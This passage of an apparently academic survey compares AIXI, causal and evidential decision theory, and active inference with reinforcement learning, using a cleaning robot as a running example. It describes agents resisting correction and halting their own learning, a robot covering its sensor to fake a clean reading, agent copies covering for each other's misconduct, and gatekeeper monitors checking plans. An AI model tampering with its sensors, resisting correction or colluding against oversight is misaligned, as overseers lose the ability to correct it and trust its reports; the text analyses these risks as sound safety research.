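Stability is also a drawback when the original utility function is wrong. A realistic agent foresees changes to itself, so it avoids accidental damage but will also resist anyone who tries to correct it. If its designers meant it to learn its utility function over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers its utility in the short run. The ignorant agent has no such reason to resist, much like the diamond-gathering agent that accepted a correction.

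### An agent outside its world

AIXI's equation separates the agent completely from its environment. The agent sends actions and receives observations and rewards, but nothing in the environment can alter the calculation itself. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on this assumption are typically "ignorant" in their sense of the word. A real cleaning robot violates the assumption because its processor is in the room it cleans.

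The equation also assumes that computation takes no time and uses no power. A real robot that spends one of its ten steps thinking has only nine left for cleaning, and may have to decide whether a better plan is worth the delay. AIXI can't represent this choice. It also can't represent its own calculation as part of the world, because its candidate environments are all computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them contains an exact copy of AIXI.

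A more practical problem is that the formalism can't describe the agent's own destruction. The equation assumes that the agent will keep choosing actions and receiving observations until step m. Suppose a robot running an approximation of AIXI considers pouring water over its own circuits. It may learn that water ruins other machines, but its own history can't include a case in which its experience stopped, so a simple program that fits this history may predict that observations will continue as usual. Designers can punish near misses with low reward, but the robot then has to generalise from a minor fault to its own destruction.

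The same limitation affects agents that have to predict one another. According to a classic result in game theory, if two players each choose the best response to their beliefs, and each gives some probability to the other's actual strategy, their play approaches an equilibrium in which neither can gain much by changing strategy. Two AIXIs fail the second condition, called a grain of truth, because neither can include the other among its hypotheses.

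*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a set of policies that includes every computable policy and the ideal agents that reason about that set. It relies on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The paper also proves that agents approach an equilibrium if each repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts as though that environment were real. This lets ideal agents reason about each other, but the model doesn't represent them as having bodies that can be damaged.

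### Causal and evidential choice

An expected-utility agent compares the outcomes of its possible actions, which it can evaluate in two main ways. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what an action would cause and holds everything else fixed. Under evidential decision theory, it treats the action as evidence and estimates how good the world is likely to be given that it acts this way. The two theories agree when an action affects the environment only as an input, as in AIXI's equation. They can differ when something else in the world depends on the agent's program, such as a copy of the agent or a prediction about it.

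Suppose two robots run identical programs. Each can clean the shared hall, which adds 2 to both robots' scores, or its own room, which adds 3 to its own score. Whatever the other robot does, a robot scores 1 more by cleaning its room, so robots that use causal reasoning both clean their rooms and score 3 each. A robot that uses evidential reasoning expects its copy to make the same choice, so it compares 4 for the hall with 3 for the room, and both robots clean the hall.

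Evidential reasoning among copies of an agent can help or harm the people in charge. The copies may interfere with each other less. But if one copy has the job of reporting another's misconduct, the same reasoning could lead them to cover for each other without communicating.

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the open one, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then under evidential reasoning the closed box alone is worth $990,000 and both boxes are worth $11,000. Under causal reasoning, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

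#### What reinforcement learners do

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied how ordinary reinforcement learners behave when the environment responds to their policy as well as their actions. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows p, the probability that the agent takes one box. One box pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two boxes pay 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. The average payoffs are

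one box: 10p
two boxes: 5 + 10p
the whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

Taking two boxes yields 5 more than taking one at every value of p, but the policy as a whole yields the most when p = 1. Always taking one box yields 10, compared with 5 for always taking two.

Learners such as Q-learning estimate the value of each action, so if they keep exploring, they discover the advantage of taking two boxes. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy such a learner settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that it uses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Taking two boxes is the only ratifiable policy here, so the learner can't settle on taking one box, even though that policy is better. A learner that stops exploring early may keep taking one box because it never finds out what taking two would pay.

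Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent picks one of two cities, and Death waits in the one that the agent's policy favours. The best policy is to choose at random with equal odds, which earns 5 on average, while always picking the same city earns 0. An ε-greedy learner always favours one action strongly, so it can't converge to even odds. Softmax learners, whose action probabilities change more gradually, reliably found the best policy in a variant of the problem, provided their randomness decreased slowly enough.

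For a more everyday case, suppose a self-driving car company tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which day it is, so careful driving looks best. Once thousands of careful cars are on the road, drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, and journeys take longer than the test suggested. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars like this. Even with a perfectly accurate record of every action in the test, a designer who relied on it would misjudge how the deployed policy performs.

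The proofs cover methods that learn action values without a world model, and most of the examples are one-step problems. Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient and model-based learners for later work. They note that earlier research usually found that learners that assign values to whole policies converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would compare policies by their value, 5 + 5p, and take one box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes up this idea with a small agent for Newcomb-like problems, which plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward among the possibilities it considers.

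Choosing how an agent reasons may not determine how it behaves. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that maximise a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent uses a decision theory to seek a high score, and the overseer also uses one to calculate that score. Which of the two describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation, so an agent that reasons causally may still act according to its overseer's evidential reasoning.

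## Active inference and goals given as expected observations

Unlike an expected-utility agent, an active inference agent gives each outcome a probability instead of a utility, and acts to make the probable outcomes happen. Jan Kulveit, who heads a research group on AI alignment and complex systems, gave the example of a cup of tea in Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. A person predicts that they are holding the cup, but their hand is empty. They can either correct the prediction or make it true by picking up the cup.

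### A principle about living things and a method for building agents

The free energy principle is a claim about living systems and other things that hold together over time. The neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced it about twenty years ago to describe the brain. Active inference, as engineers use the term, shares the principle's vocabulary but is a method for building agents.

According to de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, the principle rests on three assumptions:

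- The system and its surroundings change according to a fixed rule plus random noise.
- The system keeps to a limited range of conditions, as a body keeps to a narrow range of temperatures, and the probability of each condition stays the same over time.
- The inside of the system and the outside world affect each other only through a boundary made up of the system's senses and actions.

The system therefore tends to drift back from improbable conditions to probable ones. An observer can describe this drift as the system forming beliefs about the world and acting to confirm them, but de Vries notes that the equations don't require this description. The observer supplies it, just as an observer can assign a broken thermostat a goal that fits its behavior.

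Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists now largely accept that the brain predicts its sensory inputs. The claim that the same mechanism produces actions is more controversial. Kulveit also suspects that attempts to explain everything with the free energy principle are too ambitious.

An active inference robot computes its objective in its own program, as a planner does, and this works whether or not brains do the same. Its safety therefore depends on the objective and the model that somebody gave it.

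### Two kinds of free energy

Variational free energy measures how badly an agent's beliefs account for an observation it has already received:

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)]

P(s) is what the agent believed about the state before the observation o, and Q(s) is what it believes now. P(o | s) is the probability of the observation in each state, and E averages over Q. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[q ‖ p] = Σ q ln(q/p), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The first term penalises large changes in belief, and the second rewards beliefs that make the observation probable.

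Exact Bayesian updating gives the lowest possible variational free energy, −ln P(o), which is called surprise. Suppose the cleaning robot has just cleaned with its sensor open. The sensor reads "clean" with probability 0.8, for a surprise of 0.22, and "dirty" with probability 0.2, for a surprise of 1.61, so the average surprise is 0.50. If the sensor is covered, it always reads "clean" and the surprise is always zero.

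Variational free energy can't rank actions, because their results haven't arrived yet. For that, the agent uses expected free energy, which Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, write in two equivalent ways:

G = D[Q(o) ‖ P\*(o)] + E[H(o | s)]

G = −E[ln P\*(o)] − information gain

Q(o) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows a plan, and P\*(o) is its preference distribution. In the first version, the divergence between them is called risk. The other term, ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. In the second version, the agent tries to observe things it prefers and to learn as much as possible about the state. Lower scores are better in both versions.

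De Vries uses the example of a robot footballer that can't see the ball to illustrate how active inference leads an agent to seek information. The robot moves to get a better view before it commits to a play.

Preferences and forecasts are easy to confuse because both are probabilities of observations. Some older papers treated them as the same. Champion and colleagues distinguish them, so an agent can forecast a dirty floor while preferring a clean one.

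### When the robot prefers a covered sensor

Suppose the robot prefers to read "clean" with probability 0.9 and "dirty" with probability 0.1. It compares one step of cleaning with an open sensor against one step with a sensor that is already covered. Cleaning gives "clean" with probability 0.8, so its risk is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044.

A covered sensor always reads "clean", so the risk of covering it is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105. Ambiguity is zero in both cases, because the state of the floor and the sensor fully determines the reading. Cleaning has the lower score, so the robot cleans.

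With a preferred probability of 0.99, the result is reversed. The second version of the formula helps to explain why (figures are rounded):

| Preferred probability of "clean" | Option | Cost of missing the goal | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Clean, sensor open | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 | Sensor covered | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | Clean, sensor open | 0.929 | 0.500 | 0.429 |
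| 0.99 | Sensor covered | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

An open sensor tells the robot whether cleaning worked, and this information is worth 0.500 however strong the preference is. The penalty for a "dirty" reading rises without limit as the preference gets stronger. The two options tie at a preferred probability of about 0.924. The value of the information is enough for the robot to keep the sensor open below that point, but above it the robot prefers the sensor covered.

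The robot rejects covering the sensor because doing so makes the reading too predictable. A perfect cleaning method would also make the sensor always read "clean", so it would get the same score of 0.105. A robot with a preference of 0.9 therefore rates an unreliable cleaning method above a perfect one.

If the robot has to fit the cover itself, it must first accept a "dirty" reading, which carries a penalty of 4.61 when the preferred probability is 0.99. The penalty at each later step is about 0.42 lower than it would be without the cover, so the robot does better by fitting the cover if the run lasts 11 steps or more. As the preferred probability approaches 1, the break-even point falls towards five steps, the same as for the reward-maximising robot.

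#### Preferring a clean floor

The designer can also place the preference on the state of the floor, in which case the score is the risk over states plus ambiguity. If the robot prefers a clean floor with probability 0.9, cleaning still scores 0.044, but any step that leaves the floor dirty scores 2.30, whatever the sensor reads. Fitting the cover only wastes a step, so the robot never does it, however strong its preference.

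But the robot also has no reason to remove a cover someone else has fitted. Cleaning with the sensor covered scores 0.044 as well, because ambiguity measures only how unpredictable the readings are, and a covered sensor's readings are perfectly predictable. The robot would keep cleaning without ever finding out whether the cleaning had worked.

As with a utility function over the floor, the program has to locate the part of the robot's world model that represents the floor. Champion and colleagues note that when the model is a neural network, designers may find it easier to place preferences on observations. The robot may then prefer to have its sensor covered, as in the earlier version.

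### Preferences that don't fit the model

A designer might want to specify preferences over both the state of the floor and the readings. Champion and colleagues show that these two sets of preferences can contradict each other. Their example has two states and two observations, and each state produces its matching observation 60% of the time.

For the robot, this would be a faulty sensor that reads the floor correctly with probability 0.6. The sensor reads "clean" 60% of the time if the floor is always clean and 40% of the time if it is always dirty, so any preference over the floor implies a rate of "clean" readings between 40% and 60%. If the designer asks for a rate of 80%, the matching preference over the floor would have to assign a probability of 2 to clean and −1 to dirty, which are not valid probabilities.

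The restriction disappears if each state produces a unique observation. It also doesn't affect agents with only one kind of preference, and Champion and colleagues stress that such agents work. But someone who tries to translate a preference over observations into one over states, perhaps to check the agent's goal, may find that no translation exists.

A preference over observations can also translate into more than one preference over states of the world. Suppose a robot's sensor works correctly when uncovered but reads "clean" whenever it is covered. A preference for reading "clean" 90% of the time then fits the goal of having the floor clean 90% of the time and the goal of having the sensor covered 90% of the time equally well.

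### Four ways to specify a preference

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri tested how the form of a preference affects behaviour. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner in four moves. They could see where they were but had to learn what each action did. Six of the 256 possible plans reached the goal.

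The researchers varied whether preferences were hard or soft and whether the agent used goal shaping. A hard preference puts nearly all its probability on one square, while a soft preference spreads it out, with more on squares nearer the target. Goal shaping gives the agent a different preference for each time step, which marks out a route, instead of one preference throughout. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

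| Preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, without shaping | A sharp drop in success around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes |
| Hard, without shaping | A smaller drop around episode 50, but slightly less success overall than with soft preferences |

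The agents without shaping found all six routes and learned more about how the grid worked. The researchers suggest that these agents might cope better if a path were blocked. The agents with hard preferences and shaping did best, but someone had worked out the route for them in advance.

The agents without shaping also came to rate some failing plans above successful ones. They had rarely tried the failing plans, so their forecasts of the outcomes were vague. A vague forecast matches a sharp preference better than a confident forecast of the wrong square does.

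Suppose an agent's preference gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. Being in a known wrong square has a risk of 4.61, while having no idea which square it will be in has a risk of 1.91. Over four moves, a familiar route that passes through three wrong squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of 13.9, while a plan whose results are completely unknown has a total risk of 7.6.

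Two other features of the design limited the damage. The agents also scored each plan on its variational free energy, which penalised vague forecasts. They chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that had it as the next step, rather than following only the best-rated plan.

### The dark-room problem

An agent that only minimized surprise would do best in a dark, silent room where nothing happened. This is the dark-room problem, a long-standing objection to the free energy principle. The cleaning robot has the same problem, because covering its sensor lowers its average surprise from 0.50 to zero.

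The usual reply is that an animal's expectations include warmth, food and company, so an empty room would soon surprise it. Kulveit described the mechanism to Filan as "fixed priors", expectations that experience can't revise. If a person's body temperature falls, the brain doesn't learn to expect a lower one. The mismatch remains until the person acts, for example by putting on a sweater. Kulveit said that without something like fixed priors, an active inference system would explore a little and then make its environment more predictable.

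Expected free energy adds a second reply, since an agent that values information has a reason to leave the room. But curiosity alone doesn't give the robot a useful goal. If it has no preference between "clean" and "dirty", it will choose an action that works exactly half the time, because it then learns most from the reading.

The first reply answers the objection, but only by adding goals that don't follow from minimising surprise. Evolution supplied these goals for animals, and a designer has to supply them for a robot. The goals can also be wrong in familiar ways. Filan asked Kulveit what stops someone who predicts seeing a cup from looking at a picture of one. The cleaning robot could likewise fulfil its prediction by covering its sensor.

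### Claims that active inference is safer

Several researchers argue that active inference would make advanced AI easier to control because of how readable the agent's beliefs are, how it handles uncertainty, and how people can change its preferences.

#### Readable beliefs

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Inference* that an observer can reconstruct why an active inference agent acted, because the agent has separate tables for its beliefs, preferences and predictions and combines them by a known formula. If the agent behaves strangely, the cause must be in one of the tables.

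A small agent's preferences are easy to inspect. Anyone could find the 0.99 in the cleaning robot's preferences and work out that the robot will favour a covered sensor. But Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, concedes that in complex environments, preferences written as tables of numbers are no more transparent than a neural network's weights.

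Wen proposes writing the beliefs and preferences in ordinary language and having a language model reason with them. Wen hasn't built or tested the system and acknowledges that using language may not make it transparent. Wen also warns that models trained on written principles may learn to produce safe-sounding text that has little to do with their behaviour. That warning seems to apply equally to a language model that writes down its own beliefs.

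#### Caution under uncertainty

Wen also argues that minimising surprise makes an agent naturally averse to risk and responsive to correction. The grid experiment is evidence against the claim about risk, since its agents sometimes favoured plans because they didn't know where they led. That was harmless in a grid, but a robot that had never put a wet mop near an electrical outlet might be drawn to try it.

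An active inference agent may seek uncertainty or avoid it, depending on the formula it uses to score plans. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compare expected free energy, which rewards information gain, with a variant called the free energy of the future, which counts it against a plan. They suggest the free energy of the future for safety-critical uses and expected free energy for work such as research, where exploration is welcome.

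The cautious choice also has a drawback. If we reverse the sign of the information gain in the robot's score, cleaning with an open sensor rises from 0.044 to about 1.05 while the covered sensor stays at 0.105, so the robot now prefers the covered sensor even when its goal is weak.

#### Preferences as a point of control

Wilson and colleagues claim that as agents become more capable, people will have to rely less on external constraints and more on adjusting the agents' preferences. Their evidence is a calculation for a two-step maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The sides are assigned at random, and a cue shows which side has the cheese. Once the agent goes left or right, it can't leave that side.

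Empowerment measures the agent's control. It is roughly the number of different results the agent can choose between, expressed in bits. The agent starts with 1 bit, because left and right look the same to it. It has 1.58 bits after visiting the cue and 0 bits in the trap.

The calculation shows that information can increase an agent's control over what happens to it. The calculation doesn't test any method of controlling the agent, so the claim about constraints remains a conjecture. The empowerment measure also depends on how the modeller divides up the observations. Wilson and colleagues note that in a standard software version of the maze, empowerment is at its maximum before the agent moves.

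In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues propose that an agent should learn other agents' models of the world, which contain their preferences, and then act to fulfil those preferences. As an illustration, they sketch a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which an agent acts cautiously to minimise harm to others. The paper is a research roadmap and reports no experiments. Such an agent would still need some rule for whose preferences to learn and what to do when they conflict.

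Someone has to write an active inference agent's preferences or decide how the agent learns them. This amounts to designing a reward, although De Vries presents the preference model as a way to avoid designing a separate one. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* cites a proof that one form of active inference maximises reward in problems of limited length.

Some goals may even be harder to write as probabilities, because the penalty for an outcome depends on the logarithm of its probability. If a designer makes a dirty floor ten times less probable than a clean floor, a broken vase has to be ten billion times less probable than a clean floor to count ten times as much as a dirty one. Few people have useful intuitions about numbers like that. Walters and colleagues avoid the problem by writing an ordinary loss function first and converting it into probabilities.

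### Gatekeepers on a simulated highway

Walters and colleagues also ran the most substantial safety experiment in this group. In it, a separate gatekeeper program checks an agent's plans against the preferences of the people responsible. The agent doesn't see these preferences, which is meant to make them harder to exploit.

The test used 24 simulated cars on a highway. Twelve were background traffic, and the other twelve began with an aggressive driving style that allowed tailgating and risky lane changes. Gatekeepers controlled four of those twelve cars in one condition and all twelve in another. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures ten steps ahead. It scored them for speed, collisions and safe distances, and averaged its result with those of nearby gatekeepers. If the predicted risk was too high, it switched its car to a defensive style until the risk fell.

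Over 1,200 runs of each condition, gatekeepers on all twelve cars substantially reduced crashes compared with constant aggressive driving. For the first half of a run, crashes were about as rare as with constant defensive driving, and the cars went nearly as fast as the aggressive ones. Later, crashes became more frequent than with constant defensive driving. Gatekeepers on only four cars produced a slight but measurable improvement. Collisions occurred in every condition, even when all twelve cars drove defensively throughout.

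The experiment supports the use of gatekeepers but reveals little about active inference. The simulation gave the gatekeepers all the information they needed, so Walters and colleagues dropped the uncertainty terms from their measure. They acknowledge that the remaining measure is identical to expected utility with later losses discounted. A planner or an expected-utility agent could have done the same job. The gatekeepers also predicted traffic with an accurate simulator, which avoided the errors that a learned world model would introduce.

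### Limited scale

Like other planners, active inference agents face an explosion in the number of possible plans. Champion and colleagues mention tree search as one remedy.

Da Costa and colleagues point to AXIOM, an active inference system that learned to play arcade games within 10,000 steps, using less data and computation than deep reinforcement learning. Arcade games are much more complex than a three-by-three grid, but still far simpler than the open-ended work people want advanced agents to do.

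De Vries calls the theoretical case for active inference solid but the engineering case "largely unvalidated". Researchers have demonstrated most of the claimed advantages only in small experiments, the software is immature, and few engineers have the necessary training. The safety claims have even less support, because agents small enough for people to read all their beliefs are too small to do much harm.

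## Whether active inference and reinforcement learning describe different agents

If active inference and reinforcement learning only use different names for the same parts, the known dangers of badly chosen rewards apply to both. If they describe different agents, active inference may avoid some of those dangers and introduce new ones.

### Turning a reward into a preference

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, use a standard formula to turn a reward function R into a preference distribution:

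P\*(x) = exp(βR(x)) / Σ exp(βR(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. The positive number β sets how strongly the agent prefers high rewards. In the other direction, the reward is the logarithm of the preferred probability, divided by β, plus a constant.

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward is 1 for reading "clean" and 0 for reading "dirty". If β is 2.2, the preferred probability of "clean" is e^2.2/(e^2.2 + 1) = 0.9. If β is 4.6, it is 0.99. The same reward therefore produces both of the preferences that led the robot to opposite decisions about its sensor.

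Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change a reinforcement learner's best policy. It can change what an active inference agent does, because expected free energy also includes information gain, which doesn't grow with β. Leaving out a constant, the robot maximises

β × expected reward + information gain.

Cleaning with an open sensor has an expected reward of 0.8 and an information gain of 0.50. Cleaning with a covered sensor gives a reward of 1 and no information. The robot therefore prefers the covered sensor when 0.2β exceeds 0.50, or when β is above 2.5. One unit of information is worth 1/β units of reward.

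*Active Inference: Demystified and Compared* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) argues that active inference needs no separate setting to balance exploration against reward. De Vries similarly notes that reinforcement learning often adds exploration as an extra component, while active inference has a single objective. But a designer using active inference still has to set the balance through the strength of the preferences, and could easily overlook this.

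### When the two agents act alike

Da Costa and colleagues consider an agent that knows the transition probabilities and the reward function. They prove that as the strength of its preferences, β, grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy is also one with the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent picks the one whose future states are least predictable. A similar result holds for an agent that can't see the state but infers it exactly.

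Picking the best plan isn't always the best way to act, because a plan fixes every action in advance. Suppose the robot has two steps left and there is a spill behind a closed door. The spill is equally likely to be water, which needs a mop, or crumbs, which need a vacuum cleaner. Using the right tool earns a reward of 10, and using the wrong one earns nothing. The robot could instead spend both steps cleaning the stairs, for a guaranteed reward of 6.

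The plans "open the door, then mop" and "open the door, then vacuum" each earn 5 on average, so an agent that compares fixed plans cleans the stairs instead. But a robot that opened the door would see the spill and choose the right tool, earning 10.

The standard active inference scheme makes this mistake. It gives each plan a weight based on its expected free energy, adds up the weights of all plans that start with the same action, and takes the action with the highest total. Da Costa and colleagues show that, with extremely strong preferences, this is optimal for planning one step ahead but not, in general, for planning further. Because the agent replans at every step, it would pick the right tool if the door were open, but it never opens the door.

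A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, avoids the problem. It works backward from the last step, finding the best action in each state the agent might reach and using those results to choose the action before. The Bellman equation works the same way, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide as β grows without limit. In that limit, the scheme is optimal over any finite horizon. In practice, sophisticated inference usually relies on approximate beliefs, so its performance depends on how accurate they are.

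### How far apart they are otherwise

With weaker preferences, the bonus for information matters. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) compares active inference with the best possible reinforcement learner for a world the agent can't fully see. This Bayes-optimal learner treats its own belief as the state and chooses actions according to how they will change that belief. It also seeks information, but only when it expects that to bring more reward.

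Wei shows that standard active inference solves a similar problem over beliefs, with two changes. The agent plans as if it will make no more observations, and its reward includes a bonus for information gain. The two changes partly cancel out. In the door example, the robot's fixed plans leave out the benefit of seeing the spill, but the bonus restores some of it. The robot opens the door if the information is worth more than 1 unit of reward, the difference between 6 and 5.

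Wei puts an upper limit on how much reward each agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal learner. Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and let g be the average information gain under the optimal policy. The limits are

without the bonus: Ah + KγRh²g

with the bonus: Ah + KγRh²g − Khg.

R is the size of the largest reward, A measures how poor the agent's choices are in the situations that the optimal policy reaches, and K depends on how much the agents differ in the situations they reach. The bonus lowers the limit on the loss, but this doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, and the reduction is small over long horizons. If R is 1, the last term cancels 11% of the middle one when γ is 0.9, and only 1% when γ is 0.99.

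The theorem needs strong assumptions. One is that the active inference agent's choices are, on average, at least as close to optimal as those of the agent without the bonus, which is part of what a reader might want proved. Another is that every action yields at least 2 units of information. A sensor with two readings can supply at most ln 2, or about 0.69 units, so the theorem doesn't cover the cleaning robot. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many problems information stops being valuable after a few steps, so all three agents behave almost identically.

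The bonus can also mislead the agent. Suppose cleaning the stairs earns 12, which makes it the best choice even for a robot that would pick the right tool. A standard active inference robot still opens the door if the information bonus exceeds 7 units of reward. A sophisticated one opens it if the bonus exceeds 2, because it adds the bonus to the reward it already expects from using the information. Wei warns that such an agent may be "distracted" from its task unless its preferences are strong enough.

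### The frozen lake experiment

Sajid and colleagues compared the two approaches in a version of FrozenLake, a standard test for reinforcement learning. The agent crosses a three-by-three grid to reach a frisbee and must avoid a hole. The frisbee is in one of two squares and the hole is in the other. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or after 15 steps, and reaching the frisbee scores 100.

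The researchers tested two Q-learning agents, a Bayesian reinforcement learner and two active inference agents. The Bayesian learner kept probabilities for how the grid worked and where the reward was, and explored by acting on samples from those probabilities. One active inference agent preferred the frisbee to the hole by 8 units on the logarithmic scale, a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. The other had no preferences. Each agent played 500 episodes, and the researchers repeated this 200 times. The frisbee stayed in place in one condition and swapped places with the hole five times in the other.

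| Agent | Average score, fixed frisbee | Average score, moving frisbee |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random actions phased out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

After the first swap, the active inference agent recovered within one episode, while the reinforcement learners did badly for about 40 episodes. The Bayesian learner took longer to adapt after each swap because it had accumulated more evidence for the old layout.

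Active inference's apparently large advantage here probably comes from the model the researchers gave the agent. That model included a variable for which of the two layouts was in force, so one surprising result was enough to reveal a swap. The Bayesian learner had no such variable and had to unlearn its old estimates. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that with further design choices the Bayesian learner might have performed similarly.

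#### The same goal, or none

When all the agents had equivalent goals and the frisbee stayed in place, they differed very little. With a reward of 100 for the frisbee and −100 for the hole, the Bayesian learner scored 99.8 and the active inference agent 99.5. With only the penalty for the hole, every agent scored zero and wandered until time ran out. The two agents that reasoned about probabilities avoided both squares, since either might contain the hole and neither offered a reward.

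On a frozen lake with a hole and a frisbee, and with no rewards or preferences, Q-learning went in circles and scored zero. The Bayesian learner scored 40 and active inference scored 44, because both kept exploring. An agent driven by curiosity alone has no reason to avoid the hole, since falling in reveals the frisbee's location just as well as finding the frisbee does. In this task that loses a few points, but a robot equally curious about safe and dangerous outcomes could do real damage.

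In a further test, the active inference agent learned its preferences from the outcomes it experienced. When it fell into the hole by chance early on, it came to prefer holes. A version that was also learning how the lake worked went straight to the hole after five trials. Sajid and colleagues count an agent as successful if it settles into consistent behaviour, so this one succeeded by their standard. They concede that such "ulterior motives" are undesirable when a designer has a particular goal. A reinforcement learner with a fixed reward may also pursue the wrong goal, but the failure would still show in its reward.

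### What later comparisons add

*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) used a variant of expected free energy on harder tasks with continuous movement. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a goal and receives no reward until it gets there. The agent mastered this in one episode, while the same agent without the information bonus usually failed. In another task, Cup Catch, random actions were enough to find the reward, and the bonus made little difference.

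The active inference agent also controlled a simulated running animal substantially better than soft actor-critic, a leading reinforcement learning method, did after 100 episodes. But soft actor-critic has no world model, whereas the active inference agent learned one and planned with it, so the result may show the advantage of having a model. The Mountain Car result is better evidence for the information bonus, though a reinforcement learner can also use a similar bonus.

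According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), active inference often performs about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. Most practical active inference agents rely on learned world models, and often on explicit planning, so they can share the weaknesses of other planners, such as exploiting errors in the model.

### Which formalism is more general

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that active inference is more general than reinforcement learning. They derive expected free energy from the physical assumption that a sufficiently detailed description of the environment's history determines everything the agent observes and does. Any reinforcement learner that meets their assumptions then behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. Maximising reward becomes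 a special case in which information has no value of its own.

In this derivation, the "preferences" are the probabilities of what will happen to the agent and its surroundings, given the past. A robot that regularly covers its sensor therefore counts as preferring a covered sensor. Much like the result that every policy maximises some utility function, the derivation gives researchers a common language for comparing agents but doesn't rule out any behaviour. Wei also notes that it remains an open question whether real environments satisfy the physical assumption.

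Supporters have a better argument, based on the drive for information. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* points out that information gain depends on what the agent believes, so no value function defined on states of the world can represent it. This sets active inference apart from reinforcement learning in its simplest form. But a reward can also depend on beliefs. Wei uses such a reward to describe active inference, and cites earlier work on POMDPs that does the same.

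The case that setting preferences is just reward design draws on common research practice. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* reports that when researchers test active inference agents in environments built for reinforcement learning, they commonly treat the environment's reward as the observation the agent prefers. Whoever designed the reward has then also designed the preferences. Agents given the same reward can still behave differently at different values of β.

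Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues also describe active inference as a recipe for safe decisions, partly because they expect it to avoid risks. Translating its preferences into rewards casts doubt on this. An outcome with a preferred probability of one in a billion carries a penalty of 20.7, but a designer can give a reinforcement learner the same penalty. When the agent can see the state, minimising expected free energy also makes it prefer unpredictable futures. It would choose an even chance of 10 or nothing over a certain reward of 5, although both have the same average reward.

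### Which safety arguments carry across

Arguments about badly chosen goals in reinforcement learning apply almost unchanged to active inference, because a mistaken reward translates into an equally mistaken preference. Proofs about what an optimal reward maximiser would do, whether they show safety or danger, apply to an active inference agent only if it has extremely strong preferences, accurate beliefs and a planning method that accounts for later observations.

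An agent's incentive to tamper depends on how the designer specifies the goal. A preference over the state of the floor removes the incentive to cover the sensor, as a utility function over the floor does, but treating the environment's reward as a preferred observation restores it. An agent that calculates its plans from a written preference also avoids the gap between the reward and what a trained policy pursues, though an agent that learns its preferences from experience may not.

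The drive for information is the main real difference between active inference and reinforcement learning, and weakening it makes an agent safer in some ways and less safe in others. Stronger preferences would make the cleaning robot less inclined to experiment with a wet mop, but above β = 2.5 it would prefer to have its sensor covered.

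## Shutdown and correction in each formalism

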